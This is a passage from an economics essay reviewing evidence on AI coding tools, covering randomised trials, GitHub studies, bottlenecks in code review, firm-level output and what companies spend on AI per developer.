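Their calculation starts from spending on AI computing, which they estimate from electricity use, the types of chip in data centres and rental prices. This spending rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, a little over 140% a year. They assume that half of the computing goes to training and research and half to inference (running finished models for users).

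Estimates of output growth depend mostly on the price index. For inference, Korinek and McKelvey track the cheapest model at each level of performance on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The price per token at constant performance fell by about 97% a year. Answers also became about 2.2 times as long each year, which offset some of the saving, so the effective price fell by 94%, or roughly 16-fold. Combined with the growth in spending, this means inference output grew nearly 39-fold a year. Training output grew more slowly, at nearly 800% a year, because the computing needed to train a model of given performance fell only about threefold.

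They then define "AI GDP" as the value that AI computing adds after subtracting inputs such as electricity and labour. In 2025 this was about $250 billion at current prices. At 2023 prices, it comes to $31 trillion, slightly more than the country's entire nominal GDP in 2025. Nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices, so the figure is a poor measure of what the output was worth to its users.

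The blog post *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (Conversable Economist, 2026) makes a similar objection. Extra speed and power may be very valuable up to a point and less valuable after that, so a 2,000% increase in quality-adjusted output need not mean a 2,000% increase in value. Korinek and McKelvey largely accept this, noting that the link between benchmark scores and economic usefulness is uncertain and that people sometimes use overpowered models for simple tasks.

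Another objection is that most AI output is an intermediate input, like the $25 code generator that a software design firm used to write a $100 program. Suppose the price of AI falls 16-fold and the firm still spends $25. At the old prices, the AI provider's output rises from $25 to $400, but the design firm also uses $375 more AI, so its real value added falls by $375. If the finished program is no better than before, real GDP is still $100. The accounts would miss some growth only if the firm had made better programs or more of them, and the software deflator had not captured the change.

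Korinek and McKelvey calculate an upper bound by assuming that all the quality improvements pass directly into final output. In that case, real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. They don't believe this happened, and they don't think AI is mismeasured enough today to change the headline figures materially.

Korinek and McKelvey are mostly concerned about the future. Earlier research found that statistical agencies had mismeasured computer chips and the internet, but by too little to explain weak productivity growth. They think AI could be different because it may replace human labour instead of making it more productive. AI's price would then depend more on the wages of the workers it replaces than on the price of last year's model. That price might fall more slowly, and growth in AI production could add to GDP much more directly.

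That argument is reasonable, but the ten-developer example suggests a limit. The AI tool replaces $1.0 million of developers' pay and costs $0.3 million. If its price falls by another 94% and the company uses the same amount, the bill drops to about $0.02 million, a further saving of $0.28 million. Even free AI would save only a further $0.3 million on this system. Any larger gain has to come from replacing more labour or building software that was previously too expensive.

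## Measuring how much faster developers work

The ten-developer example assumes that an AI coding tool doubles what each developer produces. To measure a real gain, researchers have to compare what developers do with AI to what the same developers would have done without it, and they can observe only one of the two. They can estimate the difference by withholding the tool from some developers at random, comparing developers who use it with developers who don't, or asking developers how much it helps.

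The results also come in different units. Some measure the time saved per task and others the increase in tasks finished per hour, and headlines often call both "faster". If AI cuts the time a task takes by a fraction $s$, the number of tasks a developer can finish in an hour rises by a fraction $s/(1-s)$. A 20% cut in time therefore means 25% more tasks per hour, and a 50% cut means twice as many.

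### Early trials of autocomplete

In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random which developers get the AI tool. Developers with and without it should then be alike on average in skill and enthusiasm, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the tool.

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, ran one of the first such trials with professional programmers. In May and June 2022 they hired 95 freelancers, mostly from India and Pakistan, and gave 45 of them GitHub Copilot. Everybody wrote the same simple web server in JavaScript, and faster work earned more money. Timing stopped when the program passed twelve automatic tests. Among the 70 people who finished, those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161. That is 56% less time (95% confidence interval: 21% to 89%), or about 2.3 times as many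 tasks per hour.

Giving all the developers the same task makes the comparison clean, but few developers spend their days writing small programs from scratch. Basic web servers also probably appear many times in an AI model's training data. Three of the study's four authors worked at Microsoft or GitHub, which sells Copilot. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) found a smaller effect at Google, where developers were about 21% faster with AI tools.

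*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer, covering 4,867 developers doing their ordinary jobs. Each company gave a random group access to Copilot, or earlier access than their colleagues. Developers who used it completed 26% more pull requests a week, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points. Two standard errors either side gives a range of about 5% to 47%, so the trials are fairly convincing evidence of a gain but leave its size uncertain.

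The range is wide partly because many developers did not use the tool. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those with access signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminder emails eventually raised this to 42.5%, but the control group got access soon afterwards. Output was also very uneven. A given developer at Microsoft completed no pull requests in 63% of weeks.

To allow for low uptake, Cui and colleagues estimated the effect on people who used the tool. They did this, roughly, by dividing the difference in output between the groups by the difference in use. For example, if the group with access completes 10% more tasks, and 40% of that group uses the tool because of the offer, the gain per user is 25%. The 26% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to a whole workforce. In all three companies, around 30 to 40% of engineers never tried Copilot. If they gained nothing, the average gain across everyone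 with access was closer to 17%.

Another weakness of counting pull requests is that developers can split the same work into smaller pieces. The trials' other outcomes are hard to reconcile. Commits rose by 14%, with a standard error of 10 points, while builds (attempts to compile the code into a working program) rose by 38%. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, notes that the share of successful builds fell by 5.5 percentage points, which suggests that some developers were working by trial and error.

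### Experienced developers who became slower

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to avoid these problems in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour to continue that work. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take. A simulated coin flip then determined whether AI was allowed for each task, so developers couldn't make the AI look better by redefining their tasks afterwards.

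The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. When they could use AI, mostly the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models, they took 19% longer, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Before the trial they had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after it they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts predicted even larger savings, with economists forecasting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

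Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the model and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well, and their projects averaged over a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues warn that developers working on small new projects, or in code they don't know, could still have gained a lot.

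The same trial is a good argument against measuring productivity in lines of code. On tasks forecast to take the same time, developers wrote 47% more lines when AI was allowed but took 19% longer, so they wrote roughly 24% more lines per hour. A researcher who counted only lines would have reported a productivity gain even though AI slowed the developers down. *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (Mohamed, Assi and Guizani, 2026) reviews 39 studies and argues that no single metric is enough, although only 15% of those studies looked at more than three aspects of productivity.

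### Why METR struggled to repeat the trial

AI tools improved quickly after that trial, so METR (2026) started a new one in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more), though both intervals include zero.

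METR thinks the true gains were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half their work without AI, and those who expected the most from AI were the most likely to refuse. Cutting pay to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50% admitted to holding back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty.

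A few missing tasks can distort the result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI cuts five of them to 24 minutes and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 40% of her time overall. If she keeps four of the five faster tasks out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of only 13%.

Task times also became unreliable, because developers who set an agent to work often switched to another task while they waited and then couldn't easily say how long either had taken. Some also produced work of different quality with and without AI, and one completed none of the tasks where AI was not allowed. METR describes the data as "only very weak evidence" of how much the gain has grown since early 2025.

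A different design might help, but each has problems. Researchers could set fixed tasks, as Peng and colleagues did, but the tasks would be less realistic. They could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. That would stop developers from picking tasks to suit the tool, but even fewer AI enthusiasts would sign up if they might have to work without AI for the whole trial.

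### Comparing developers by how much AI they use

Without a trial, researchers can compare developers who chose to use AI with those who didn't. Suppose adopters complete twelve pull requests a month and non-adopters eight. The adopters look 50% more productive, but if they were already completing eleven before they had the tool, most of that gap isn't due to AI. Following the same developers over time controls for fixed differences in skill, but not for other changes that happen at the same time, for example if a developer started using AI because she had just begun a busy new project.

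Sometimes the timing of a tool's release allows a fairer comparison. Imas describes a study that made use of Copilot initially supporting only some programming languages, and found 37 to 55% more commits. Another study, of Copilot's gradual roll-out, found only 5.5% more. The studies cover different developers and projects, but their estimates differ so much that neither should be treated as Copilot's general effect.

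Daniotti et al. (2026, *Science*) measured how much each developer used AI, not just who had access to it. They collected over 30 million GitHub commits made by about 160,000 developers from 2019 to 2024 and examined Python functions (self-contained blocks of code). Most of these functions have no label showing whether a person or an AI wrote them, so the researchers trained a classifier to tell them apart.

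The classifier's examples of human-written code were mainly functions from 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed. To produce matching AI examples, one language model described each function in English and another wrote code from the description. The classifier then learned to distinguish two sets of functions that did much the same things.

It still makes mistakes, so the share of functions it flags needs a correction. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, the preprint of the same study, give the formula

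$\hat{y} = \dfrac{d - f}{t - f}$

where $\hat{y}$ is the estimated share of AI-written functions, $d$ the share that the classifier flags, $t$ the share of AI-written functions it correctly flags in tests, and $f$ the share of human-written ones it flags by mistake. If it catches 90% of AI functions, wrongly flags 10% of human ones, and flags 34% of all functions, the estimated AI share is 30%.

By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of US developers' Python functions. Daniotti et al. compare each developer's work across quarters and estimate that going from no AI to a 29% share raised commits by 3.6%. The whole effect came from senior developers, whose commits rose by 6.2%. Early-career developers used AI more but showed no significant gain, the opposite of what Cui et al. found at Microsoft.

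The true effect may be larger, because errors in measuring each person's AI use pull the estimate towards zero. Daniotti and colleagues also checked the period before 2022, when any AI use the classifier detected was probably a false alarm, and found that detected use did not predict commits. This sensible check doesn't rule out the busy-new-project problem, and they acknowledge that their design is not ideal for identifying cause and effect.

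### From extra commits to billions of dollars

The preprint values AI-assisted coding at $9.6 to $14.4 billion a year for the United States. The calculation multiplies the percentage increase in commits by what the country spends on wages for coding:

$V = g \times W$

If $g$ is 2.4% and $W$ is between $400 billion and $600 billion, $V$ is between $9.6 billion and $14.4 billion. The version in *Science* uses higher values for both $g$ and $W$ and gives an estimate of $23 billion to $38 billion.

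| | Preprint (2025) | *Science* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| AI share of US Python functions, end of 2024 | 30% | 29% |
| Increase in commits | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| Annual US spending on coding labour | $400–600bn | $637–1,063bn |
| Annual value of the extra code | $9.6–14.4bn | $23–38bn |
| Value using larger effects from other studies | $64–96bn | $38–167bn |

More of the increase between the two versions comes from the spending estimate than from the effect of AI. Nobody records how much the US spends on coding, as distinct from employing programmers. For the preprint, the researchers took survey data on the tasks in almost 900 occupations and asked a language model how much of each task was programming. The total ranged from $440 billion to $746 billion, depending on how they worded the question and which data they used. Even the lowest estimate is well above the $255 billion wage bill for software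 developers and testers alone.

The calculation also assumes that open-source Python is typical of all code. If AI had no effect on code in other languages, the *Science* estimate would shrink to between $4 billion and $6 billion. The calculation further assumes that each extra commit is as valuable as the average one. If AI mostly helps people make small changes they would otherwise have skipped, 3.6% more commits could be worth much less than 3.6% of the wage bill.

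Commits per quarter also depend on hours worked. A developer who enjoys working with AI and so works longer evenings will produce more commits without being more productive per hour. The calculation doesn't subtract the cost of the AI tools, and the main estimates ignore any fall in the price of code. The $9.6 to $14.4 billion is therefore an estimate of the gross value of extra code at old prices, not an addition to GDP. Even if all of it were added to GDP, it would be only 0.03 to 0.05% of GDP.

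The higher estimates rest on awkward arithmetic. The preprint multiplies the time savings from the Peng and Paradis trials by the 30% AI share, as if AI had written all of the code in those trials. It then averages the results with the 26% from Cui and colleagues, which it doesn't scale down.

All of these figures describe 2024, before coding agents were in wide use.

### Estimates for coding agents

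Evidence on agents is much weaker than evidence on autocomplete, and there is still no clean trial of the agents people use today. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) describes every earlier productivity study it reviews as a study of completion or chat tools. That is slightly exaggerated, since developers in METR's study could use the agent built into Cursor.

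The simplest alternative is to ask workers. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. Median answers to questions about the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. Both answers can be honest. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour that would have taken two days by hand, but if she would never have built it without AI, she hasn't gained two days' worth of useful work.

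People may also misjudge their own speed. The developers in METR's first trial overestimated their gain by about 40 percentage points, while Peng's freelancers underestimated theirs, guessing 35% when the measured figure was 56%. There are also reasons to be cautious about the survey. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value. Seven respondents put their gain at ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

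Another approach estimates time savings from agent transcripts. METR (2026) took 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members using Claude Code in January 2026 and had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work without AI. The estimates were between 1.5 and 13 times as long as the staff actually spent. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound. The transcripts leave out work done without the agent, so someone who works four times as fast for half the day and at normal speed in meetings for the other half is only 2.5 times as productive overall. The estimates also include tasks that people wouldn't have done without AI, which made up about 47% of the estimated time in a sample from one staff member.

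Epoch AI, a research group, applied a similar method to 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of their working days produced code that would have taken an engineer more than 24 hours to write unaided, up from 2% a year earlier. The 2% comes from only two days out of 101, but the share was also lower at the end of 2025, at 1%, when there was more data. Epoch AI regards its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different. The contributors build an AI coding tool, so they may also be unusually good at using one.

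Companies' own figures need similar care. According to O'Reilly, a technology publisher, 132 Anthropic engineers surveyed in late 2025 reported an average productivity gain of 50%, and the company's pull requests per engineer rose. The 50% figure is a self-report from people who make the product, and pull requests are a count of output. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence, adds that one developer's gain can create work for others. In data from 22,000 developers, individual gains persisted, but review times and bugs grew several times faster.

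Companies also announce what share of their code AI writes. Daniotti et al. found a share of 29% in open-source projects, which they note was close to what Microsoft and Amazon had said about their own code in 2025. In their data, that share was associated with only 3.6% more commits. Even a much higher share could mean a modest gain. If a developer used to spend a fifth of her week writing code and AI now writes 90% of it instantly, she saves at most 18% of her time, minus the time she spends checking what it wrote.

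## Checking whether more code becomes more software in use

Code adds to a country's output only when it goes into software that people use. If a developer writes twice as much but the extra code waits months for a colleague to review it, or ends up in an app that nobody opens, nobody is better off. The national accounts don't show whether in-house software is used, because BEA values it at cost. An internal tool that every employee ignores adds as much to GDP as an equally expensive one that they use all day. Researchers therefore have to track what happens to the extra code themselves.

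### A chain with human work at every stage

Demirer and colleagues describe software production as a chain of six stages: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Each later stage combines the output of the one before it. A programmer's coworkers review a pull request and ask for corrections before they merge it. Developers periodically package the project as a numbered release that users can install.

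Each step has traditionally needed a person, and a tool that speeds up only the first leaves the others as slow as before. For example, if a team's only reviewer can check ten pull requests a week, the team still merges ten when its developers start writing twenty. Economists call a step that limits output in this way a bottleneck or a weak link.

Real teams have a bit more room than that, because a reviewer can skim the easy changes and automatic tests can catch some mistakes. Demirer and colleagues allow for this with a standard production function. At each stage,

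$y = \left[\alpha x^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)\, e^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \dfrac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$

where $y$ is what the stage produces, $x$ is what arrives from the stage before, $e$ is the effort that goes in at this stage, and $\alpha$ is the weight on $x$. The important parameter is $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of the other. When $\sigma$ is close to zero, the stage needs both in fixed proportions, as with the lone reviewer. When it is above one, a flood of code can largely make up for missing review.

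Now suppose AI multiplies $x$ by $A$ and nobody changes $e$. The stage's output grows by the factor

$G = \left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}$

where $\theta$ is the percentage by which output would rise if $x$ rose by 1%.

Demirer and colleagues estimate that $\sigma$ is about 0.25 and $\theta$ about 0.75, which makes $\rho$ equal to –3. If the amount of code doubles, $A^{\rho}$ is one eighth, the bracket is 0.34, and the next stage produces 43% more. Ten times as much code yields 59% more, and so does an unlimited amount, because $A^{\rho}$ is already so close to zero at ten times that further code adds almost nothing.

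In general, when $\sigma$ is below one, the most a stage can gain is a factor of $(1-\theta)^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$. That limit is very sensitive to $\sigma$:

| Elasticity of substitution | Largest possible gain if θ = 0.5 | Largest possible gain if θ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 26% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 300% |
| 0.75 | 700% | 6,300% |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

### What happened to releases on GitHub

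The estimates come from more than 100,000 developers who adopted AI tools in 2022 or 2025. Demirer and colleagues matched each of them with a developer who had been about as active over the previous twelve weeks and who opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They chose the earlier year because many developers who appear not to use AI may be using it privately. They then compared how much each developer's activity had changed from its starting level by 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Before adoption, activity in the two groups had followed parallel trends.

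Developers may still adopt tools just as they start busy projects, so Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison for two products without AI: GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, and Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. Adopters of both showed a burst of activity that soon faded. GitHub Pro had no lasting effect, but Docker users were still making 23% more commits after the burst. Docker may itself make people more productive, so 23% is probably an upper limit on the bias from the timing of adoption. The effect of interactive AI agents was more than four times as large.

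| Increase after adoption | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Interactive agents | 741% | 109% | 65% | 26% | 20% |
| Autonomous agents | 658% | 34% | 72% | 14% | not estimated |
| All three, rounded | 1,630% | 180% | 150% | 50% | 30% |

Only about a sixth of the rise in commits therefore reached releases. The bottom row adds up effects from different groups of developers, so nobody observed a 180% rise in commits among developers who went from no AI to all three kinds of tool.

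These figures are also averages of individual percentage gains, which were largest for the least active developers. With interactive agents, the least active quarter made 217% more commits and the most active quarter 62% more, so total commits must have risen by less than the average suggests. Demirer and colleagues found that the gains shrink from one stage to the next at every level of activity, so the mix of developers doesn't explain why they shrink.

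The release figures are the least reliable. They cover only developers who had released something in the eleven weeks before adoption, which excludes most of the sample and anyone who used AI to publish their first program. Releases rose by 29% among developers who adopted Claude Code but by about 1% or less among those who adopted GitHub's interactive agent or OpenAI's Codex. Claude Code may be a better tool, or it may have attracted more skilled developers, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

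### How firm is the ceiling?

Demirer and colleagues estimated $\sigma$ and $\theta$ from autocomplete alone, because it helps only with writing code. They started with the 228% increase in lines and chose the values that best reproduced the increases at the five later stages. The table compares the measured increases with those the formula gives for autocomplete and for unlimited code.

| Stage | Measured increase | Formula, lines of code up 228% | Formula, unlimited code |
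|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 51% | 54% | 59% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 32% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 20% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 9% |

On these figures, autocomplete had already produced nearly all the increase in releases that faster coding could. Even if writing code had taken no effort at all, releases would have risen by less than half a percentage point more. The 20% increase with interactive agents is about twice the most that faster coding alone could produce, so if the model is right, agents must also help with later stages, for example by summarising changes for reviewers.

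However, the estimate of 0.25 depends heavily on the first step. Lines of code rose by 228% but files by only 51%, and this steep drop lowers $\sigma$. If AI tools make code longer than it needs to be, part of the 228% doesn't reflect extra work. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that this may affect counts of lines and files, but point out that developers using autocomplete choose whether to accept each suggestion.

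A version with $\sigma = 1$ and $\theta = 0.65$ that starts instead from the 51% rise in files fits the last four stages about as well. It gives an 8% increase in releases, against a measured 10%. With $\sigma = 1$, gains still shrink at every stage but have no ceiling. The data are therefore much stronger evidence for shrinking gains than for a hard limit. Demirer and colleagues call their production function "highly stylized" and treat the numbers as suggestive.

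The formula also keeps effort at the later stages fixed. A company whose developers spend less time writing code can ask them to spend more time reviewing it, which would raise the limit.

### More new apps, but no more use

Released software can still go unused, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces. Apple's App Store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. On Google Play, the monthly number of new apps fell for years, to 42,000 in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

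They measured use by adding up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. They had these data for every marketplace except SourceForge. Total use of new apps was roughly flat on the Apple and Google Play stores between 2024 and 2025. It fell for Chrome extensions, but that decline began before agents arrived. Meanwhile, the share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

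Either the extra apps aren't very good, or people have too little time and attention to find them. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which.

They do think they can rule out a third possibility, that the new apps suit some users better than the old ones did without increasing total use. They argue that such apps would attract at least a modest audience, whereas a growing share of new apps attract almost nobody. That conclusion seems too strong. If the number of new apps doubles and the share with at least ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten still rises by a third. An app that somebody writes for a football team of eleven may also be useful without ever getting ten ratings.

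The usage test covers only new apps, which is a bigger limitation for judging the effect on GDP. If AI tools help the makers of a popular banking app fix bugs and add features, existing users benefit, but the test doesn't measure that benefit. The marketplaces also leave out software that companies commission or write for themselves.

### Finished work inside companies

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) covers much of that missing software. It uses data from Jellyfish, whose product helps companies track their engineering teams' work. The August 2026 version draws on about 300 million work events, such as code changes, calendar entries and tasks in the project tracker Jira, at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026.

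The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton compared changes at firms that had just adopted them with changes at firms that adopted them later or not at all. This works if the two groups would have changed in similar ways without the tools. Chen and Stratton argue that timing depends largely on security checks, legal approval and pilot projects, which take longer at some firms for reasons unrelated to growth. That is plausible, although a company trying to grow quickly may also speed up its legal approval.

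After firms adopted AI assistants such as autocomplete, lines of code rose by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the effect on commits was statistically significant. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. These increases are well below the GitHub figures, partly because they average over everyone at a firm, including engineers who rarely use the tools.

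Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting resolved Jira issues (tasks whose code is running in the live product) and completed "epics" (whole projects or features). Both increased slightly after firms adopted agents, but neither increase was statistically significant. The estimates rule out a rise in finished work of more than 12%.

These results don't show that the amount of finished work stayed the same. The data are consistent with a 10% increase, which would be a substantial gain from the same number of engineers. Agents could also have let teams take on bigger tasks, which a simple count wouldn't capture. Chen and Stratton tested for this by training a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no change in the average predicted time. This test measures the size of tasks, but not how well the finished software works or whether customers wanted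 it.

Review seems to have held up the code. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

Chen and Stratton found no significant effect on employment either. Using LinkedIn profiles, they estimate that agents had almost exactly zero effect on a firm's total workforce, and they rule out a fall of more than 2.9%. Their estimate for engineers, based on who is active in Jellyfish, is also close to zero, but it is much less precise and rules out only a fall of more than 13.8%.

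The average adopter clearly didn't replace half its developers, as the company in the earlier example did, but it could have lost one engineer in ten without contradicting the estimates. The comparison would also miss anything that affected all firms equally, such as companies everywhere hiring fewer junior developers because they expected AI to replace them.

If these firms kept their engineers, also paid for agents and finished hardly any more work, their costs rose with no growth or wage savings in return. The extra spending might still be a sensible investment if the tools or the firms' use of them improve.

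### Newer figures show more finished work

Chen and Stratton revised their paper in November 2026. The new version covers 655 firms and runs to August 2026. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports its main figures. Lines of code now rise by 44% after firms adopt agents, and pull requests rise by 36%. Resolved issues rise by about 14%, but that increase is only borderline statistically significant.

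That estimate is higher than the 12% that the August version ruled out. The new data include five more months, in which agents improved and firms had more practice with them, but the set of firms also changed, so comparing the two versions doesn't cleanly show how the effect changed over time. If the new estimates are right, a little under two-fifths of the increase in pull requests appears as finished work. That share is much higher than the sixth of extra commits that became releases on GitHub, although the two figures cover slightly different stages.

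Review was still slow, with pull requests taking 56% longer to get approval and reviewers writing 39% more comments per change. Firms responded by moving people from coding to review. Chen and Stratton estimate that coding labour fell by 23% while review labour rose by 43%, so the bottleneck formula's assumption of fixed effort doesn't hold for these firms. Bug reports per developer didn't change significantly. Woodruff takes this as a sign that reviewers are catching AI's mistakes, but cautions that companies that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most, and that bug reports don't measure outages.

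### A company that automated its reviews

Some firms may get past the bottleneck by having AI review the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set engineers a goal of doubling their merged pull requests within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

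Developers averaged 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. He et al. attribute a rise of about 50% to developers' adoption and use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at around the same time, and AI may or may not have caused it.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Working more days explains at most a fifth of the gain.

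The company's total pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them rose by only half. AI did most of the extra reviewing. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Only 21% got a written comment from a human reviewer, down from 39%.

So far, there is no sign that this led to a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss outages and code that will be hard to maintain later. They also did not measure what the extra code achieved for customers, so their results are good evidence that a firm can merge far more code, but not that its users got much more out of the software.

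The company was also unusually well suited to using AI, because it had no limits on AI spending and many new projects. In repositories created since 2022, He and colleagues found that adopting AI raised output by 44%. Their estimate for older repositories was 12%, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. A bank that mostly maintains old systems might therefore gain much less.

### Will better AI clear the queue?

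The evidence on how agents change reviewing is mixed. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents arrived. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, the opposite of what Chen and Stratton found. But reviews changed in the same way among 228 developers in repositories without agents, so Awan attributes the change to a wider shift in how people develop software. Automated review tools could be part of that shift, even in projects where no agent writes code.

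In MIT Sloan's article on their study, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer and colleagues suggest that better AI will be able to ease the bottlenecks. Their data offer some support for this. Autocomplete raised commits much more than pull requests, whereas autonomous agents did the reverse. Among early adopters of Claude Code, the effect on commits also rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. But a better agent also gives reviewers more code to check, so the review queue will shrink only if AI speeds up review more than it adds to reviewers' work.

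According to Woodruff's account of the revised paper, 79% of the firms had adopted AI review tools, yet people still did most of the reviewing. In 83% of cases, the reviewer was someone who already knew that part of the code. This makes it hard to clear the review queue by hiring, since a new reviewer has to learn the system first.

Chen and Stratton also simulated the next five years. In their model, if review keeps improving at its current pace, software output rises by 58% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341%. These are scenarios rather than forecasts, and nobody has yet measured review speeding up that quickly. Approval times alone won't show which scenario is happening, because a company can also shorten the queue by approving more changes without reading them.

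## Following the money from wages to computing and profits

The average firm in Chen and Stratton's study seems to have kept its engineers after it adopted coding agents, so it pays for AI on top of wages. Other firms hire fewer engineers, or cover the cost of AI by selling more software. Working out who gains means following each dollar a company spends on software to the person or firm that ends up with it.

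For a company that sells software, revenue divides into four parts:

$R = W + A + M + \Pi$

where $W$ is developers' pay, $A$ the AI bill, $M$ the cost of other inputs such as hosting and rent, and $\Pi$ profit. An in-house system brings in no revenue, so its budget is just $W + A + M$. If AI makes it cheaper, the saving appears in the profits of the rest of the company or in lower prices for its customers.

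The table shows what should happen to each part if AI only shifts costs, and if it leads to growth in either of two ways.

| Part of the budget | Pure cost shifting | Growth through more software | Growth through freed developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' pay | falls | holds steady or rises | falls here, rises in other work |
| AI bill | rises by about as much | rises | rises by less than pay falls |
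| Other inputs | little change | rise with the amount of software | little change |
| Profit and customers' savings | little change | usually rise | rise |

A budget alone doesn't show whether the freed developers find other work or how much of the AI bill is the provider's profit. Answering those questions also requires employment data and the provider's accounts.

### What companies pay for AI per developer

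AI providers increasingly charge by the token. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) explains that they price the tokens a model reads separately from those it writes, and that Anthropic's Opus model costs five times as much per token for writing as for reading. Reading costs still add up, because a coding agent rereads whole files and the session history at every exchange. According to Jellyfish's *How to Measure the True Cost of AI Coding Tools per Developer*, GitHub moved all its Copilot plans to usage-based billing on June 1, so a company can no longer calculate its bill by multiplying a seat price by its number of developers.

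*A coding assistant now bills $13 a day per programmer* (Rojas, 2026) puts the cost of Claude Code for large companies at $13 a day per developer, up from $6 some months earlier. That is about $3,000 a year over 230 working days, or 2% of the median US developer's pay of $134,040. At that rate, Claude Code for all 1.9 million US developers and testers would cost under $6 billion a year.

Surveys suggest that bills of this size are common, but a few companies pay far more. Jellyfish cites a Gartner finding from June 2026 that nearly a quarter of technology leaders spend $200 to $500 per developer each month on tokens, and around 6% spend more than $2,000. Spending at this level is recent. DX's *How are engineering leaders approaching 2026 AI tooling budgets?* reports that 38% of 275 engineering leaders said they were spending $101 to $500 per developer in the whole of 2025.

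Engineers quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describe even larger differences. At a games studio of about 5,000 people, managers consider $200 a month per developer too expensive. At a financial technology company of similar size, some developers spend $500 a day.

| AI spending | Annual cost per developer | Share of median pay |
|---|---|---|
| $101–500 a year (38% of leaders in DX's poll, 2025) | $101–500 | 0.1–0.4% |
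| $13 a day (Rojas, 2026) | about $3,000 | 2% |
| $200–500 a month (nearly a quarter of leaders, 2026) | $2,400–6,000 | 2–4% |
| Over $2,000 a month (around 6% of leaders, 2026) | over $24,000 | over 18% |
| $500 a day (some developers at one company) | about $115,000 | 86% |

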